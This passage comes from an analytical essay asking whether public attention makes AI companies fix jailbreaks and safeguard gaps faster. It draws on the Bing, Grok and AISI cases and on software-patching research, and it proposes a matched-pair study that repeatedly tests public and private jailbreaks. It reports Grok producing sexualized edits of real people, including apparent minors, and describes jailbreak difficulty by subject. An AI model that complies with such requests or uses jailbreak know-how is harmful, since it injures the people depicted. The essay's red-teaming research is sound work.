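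Fear of a lawsuit can have a similar effect. OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) collects news reports from November 2023 that Microsoft had blocked certain terms in Bing's image generator amid concerns about misuse of Disney's logo. A fake Disney logo is of almost no use to an attacker, so it would rank at the bottom of a scale like Anthropic's. But Disney could sue, which gave Microsoft a reason to act quickly that had little to do with severity or embarrassment.

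### Grok's image editing

In January 2026, X and xAI restricted Grok after people had used it to undress women and children in photographs. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that users got the images with simple, direct requests. The problem was therefore a missing safeguard rather than a jailbreak. The case can't show how quickly xAI fixes jailbreaks, but it helps show what kind of pressure makes the company act.

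The images had been spreading for weeks before the main restrictions. In the second week of January, xAI limited image generation to paying users, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom announced an investigation. Kapoor also describes an analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images by AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be minors. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced another investigation and X announced the main restrictions.

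So the restrictions came weeks after the public could see the problem, but only days after governments began to act. The timing and the details of the change both suggest that the company wasn't responding to viral posts alone. X said it had stopped Grok everywhere from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. But it blocked users from generating new pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis only where such pictures are illegal. Legal risk easily explains that limit, but severity can't, because the harm to the person in the picture doesn't depend on local law.

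Dating the fix to X's announcement would also place it too early. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that Grok could still edit the images.

As at Microsoft, an employee says he warned the company internally. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. If his account is accurate, xAI disregarded internal warnings months before the public outcry, but the coverage doesn't say whether he warned about image editing in particular.

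An earlier incident is better evidence that embarrassment can speed up a fix. In February 2025, users shared screenshots in which Grok said that Elon Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Fortune (2025) reports that within about a week of Grok 3's release, xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, had called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it. This wasn't a jailbreak either, but nobody could use the answer to attack anything, so a company that ranked problems by how much capability they gave attackers would have put it last. It may also have been very easy to fix, which would help explain the speed.

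### Where companies put their effort

The best evidence that severity matters comes from comparing subjects within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributes the difference to companies' "dedicated investment" in defenses, such as separate classifiers and extra training, against a subset of dangerous requests.

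General improvement in the models doesn't seem to explain it. In a jailbreaking contest that Davies's team ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Scores on a capability benchmark accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

This matches part of what one would expect if companies fixed the most severe jailbreaks first. A company that cares most about biological weapons would leave much else easy to jailbreak, and people would soon post the results. Davies gives this as the reason a model can look very secure in the company's own documents but very weak on Twitter. The same pattern makes it unlikely that viral posts determine most of a company's spending on safeguards, because then the subjects people post about most should be harder to jailbreak.

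These figures, though, reflect what a company did in advance more than which reports it handles first. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and he doesn't name the model. Biological weapons may also be an easier subject to safeguard, because fewer ordinary customers ask questions that resemble the forbidden ones. In that case, that ease would explain some of the difference Davies attributes to investment in the most dangerous subjects.

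His talk also contains evidence that publicity doesn't guarantee a fix. His team broke one model in about 10 minutes with a public attack they already knew. The company had released the model, or at least submitted it for testing, without blocking that attack.

Evidence about dangerous jailbreaks that the public never saw comes mostly from invited testers. Government institutes reported several to Anthropic privately, and in one case the company restructured its safeguards without any public outcry. This is consistent with prioritizing fixes by severity, but the company could also have wanted to stay on good terms with governments, so its motive is uncertain.

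The effect of publicity may differ between companies. Davies found that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, and FAR.AI found similarly large gaps in its July 2026 tests. A company with a well-funded safety team may work through private reports by severity, while another may do little until someone complains in public. Averaging across such companies would hide the difference.

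### What safety staff say about priorities

Current staff tend to emphasise severity, as Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind did in his reply to WIRED. Anthropic's factors for weapons jailbreaks also include public knowledge.

Former staff often describe a less orderly process. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that a former xAI employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. If so, xAI may have had no real safety priorities for publicity to change, and outside pressure would be the most likely cause of any fix it made.

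Current staff have reason to present their employer's decisions as principled, and people who left unhappily have reason to criticize them. Jones's account is more useful than most because he gives dates and describes where his reports went. A company's list of reported jailbreaks, with the dates it received and fixed each one, would be far better evidence than anyone's recollection, but no company appears to have published one.

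### Disclosure and patch times in software

Researchers have studied the same question for ordinary software, where there are many more cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examines whether software makers release patches sooner once a flaw is public. It uses records of flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website about computer security. Some flaws were public from the start, some became public before the maker had a patch, and others stayed private until the patch was ready, so the researchers could compare how often makers patched flaws that were already public with how often they patched those that weren't.

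*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. For example, if makers patched 2% of the remaining undisclosed flaws each day, half of the flaws would have a patch after about 34 days. If disclosure raised that rate by 137%, to 4.74% a day, half would have a patch after about 14 days.

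Software makers also patched severe flaws faster, so both publicity and severity affected what got fixed first. They were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. Arora and colleagues think this may be because CERT/CC had closer contact with the makers and provided valuable analysis. Jones's trouble with Microsoft's inbox also suggests that contact with the maker matters.

A simple comparison of the data would have given the opposite answer. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses flaws from 2001 to 2003, shows that public flaws took longer to patch than private ones. Its author suspects that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that makers dealt with those first. Severity seems to have hidden a real effect of publicity here, whereas in the invented example at the start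 of this section it made publicity look effective when it wasn't.

According to the post, private flaws took about 35% longer to patch on average than public ones, after allowing for severity and other differences. The gap was around 90% for the mildest flaws and 13% for the most severe. If something similar holds for jailbreaks, publicity mostly speeds up fixes for the mild ones.

But these percentages are shaky, and the author calls the calculation "hand waving". He treats a difference in the daily rate of patching as a difference in waiting time. If he labelled public and private flaws the way he describes, his results also mean that private flaws got *faster* patches. And for a flaw of average severity, his model gives an effect that shrinks from 2001 to 2002 and changes direction in 2003. The published study is better evidence for the effect, and the post is mainly useful as a warning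 about raw comparisons.

There are several reasons why the result may not carry over to jailbreaks:

- **Disclosure isn't virality.** A flaw counted as public once someone had published it, even if only specialists read about it. The study doesn't show what a further million readers would add.
- **Different people suffer.** A software flaw endangers the maker's own customers, who can demand a patch. A jailbreak more often endangers someone else, and customers may notice only the false positives that the repair causes.
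- **Some jailbreaks have no quick repair.** Pressure may get the posted wording blocked sooner without shortening the life of the method.
- **The starting point is different.** Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, and some don't answer private reports. If private reports go nowhere, publicity could matter more than it did in software.

Some of these differences suggest that the effect on jailbreaks is larger than 137% and others suggest that it is smaller, so the figure is unreliable even as an upper or lower limit.

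### A study that could decide the matter

A good study would compare jailbreaks that are alike in everything except how many people have seen them. Nobody would have to publish anything dangerous, because the researchers could use jailbreaks that are already public and match them with ones that other people have found and kept private. It could work like this:

1. **Collect both kinds.** The researchers watch public forums for new jailbreaks and ask finders for private ones. They keep only those they can reproduce.
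2. **Match them in pairs.** Both jailbreaks in a pair should work on the same model, cover the same subject and use a similar trick. Raters who don't know which one is public score capability gain, breadth and ease of repair. They leave out discoverability, since that is the difference under study.
3. **Report both on the same day.** The company gets equally detailed reports through the same route. Otherwise the private jailbreak might last longer simply because the company hadn't heard of it.
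4. **Test daily.** The researchers try the original wording and a set of reworded versions, and check what the model answers without a jailbreak.
5. **Record the audience.** They note the number of views each day, along with press coverage and any statement by a regulator.

Pairing jailbreaks controls for the release schedule, because an update reaches both at once. Daily view counts help separate the effect of a jailbreak being public from the effect of it being widely seen, because the researchers can compare the same jailbreak before and after its views pass a threshold they chose in advance.

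Each test also adds the jailbreak to the company's records, and the company may train a classifier on it. The researchers should therefore keep the number of attempts small and equal within each pair. Twenty attempts a day is a reasonable compromise. If all 20 fail, the success rate could still be as high as 14%, but five such days in a row lower that limit to about 3% if the attempts are independent.

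The number of jailbreaks needed depends on the size of the effect. Let *r* be the daily rate of fixes for public jailbreaks divided by the rate for private ones. A standard approximation for two groups of equal size gives the number of fixes that the researchers have to observe for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level:

Fixes needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln *r*)²

If *r* is 2.37, as in the software study, about 42 fixes are enough. If *r* is only 1.35, it takes about 350. If half the jailbreaks still work when the study ends, the researchers need twice as many jailbreaks as fixes. They would need even more to compare companies or to separate harmless jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

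Matching can't remove every difference. People may post the jailbreaks they find funny and hold back the ones they think a company will pay for, and raters may miss whatever makes one jailbreak easier to block than another. For harmless jailbreaks, the researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment. They would take jailbreaks already posted on a small forum, report all of them to the company, and choose half at random for a popular account to share, so that chance would decide which ones got the extra publicity. Doing this with dangerous jailbreaks would be irresponsible, so for those the matched pairs are probably the best available evidence.

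The analysis should separate the harmless pairs from the dangerous ones. If publicity speeds up only the harmless fixes, companies may be handling dangerous reports by severity while also fixing whatever embarrasses them. If dangerous private jailbreaks last longer than equally dangerous public ones, the likely reasons are pressure and the greater number of attackers who know the public method. The record of views would help to tell these apart. If the posted wording stops working sooner but reworded versions last just as long, publicity has sped up only the blocking of that exact wording.
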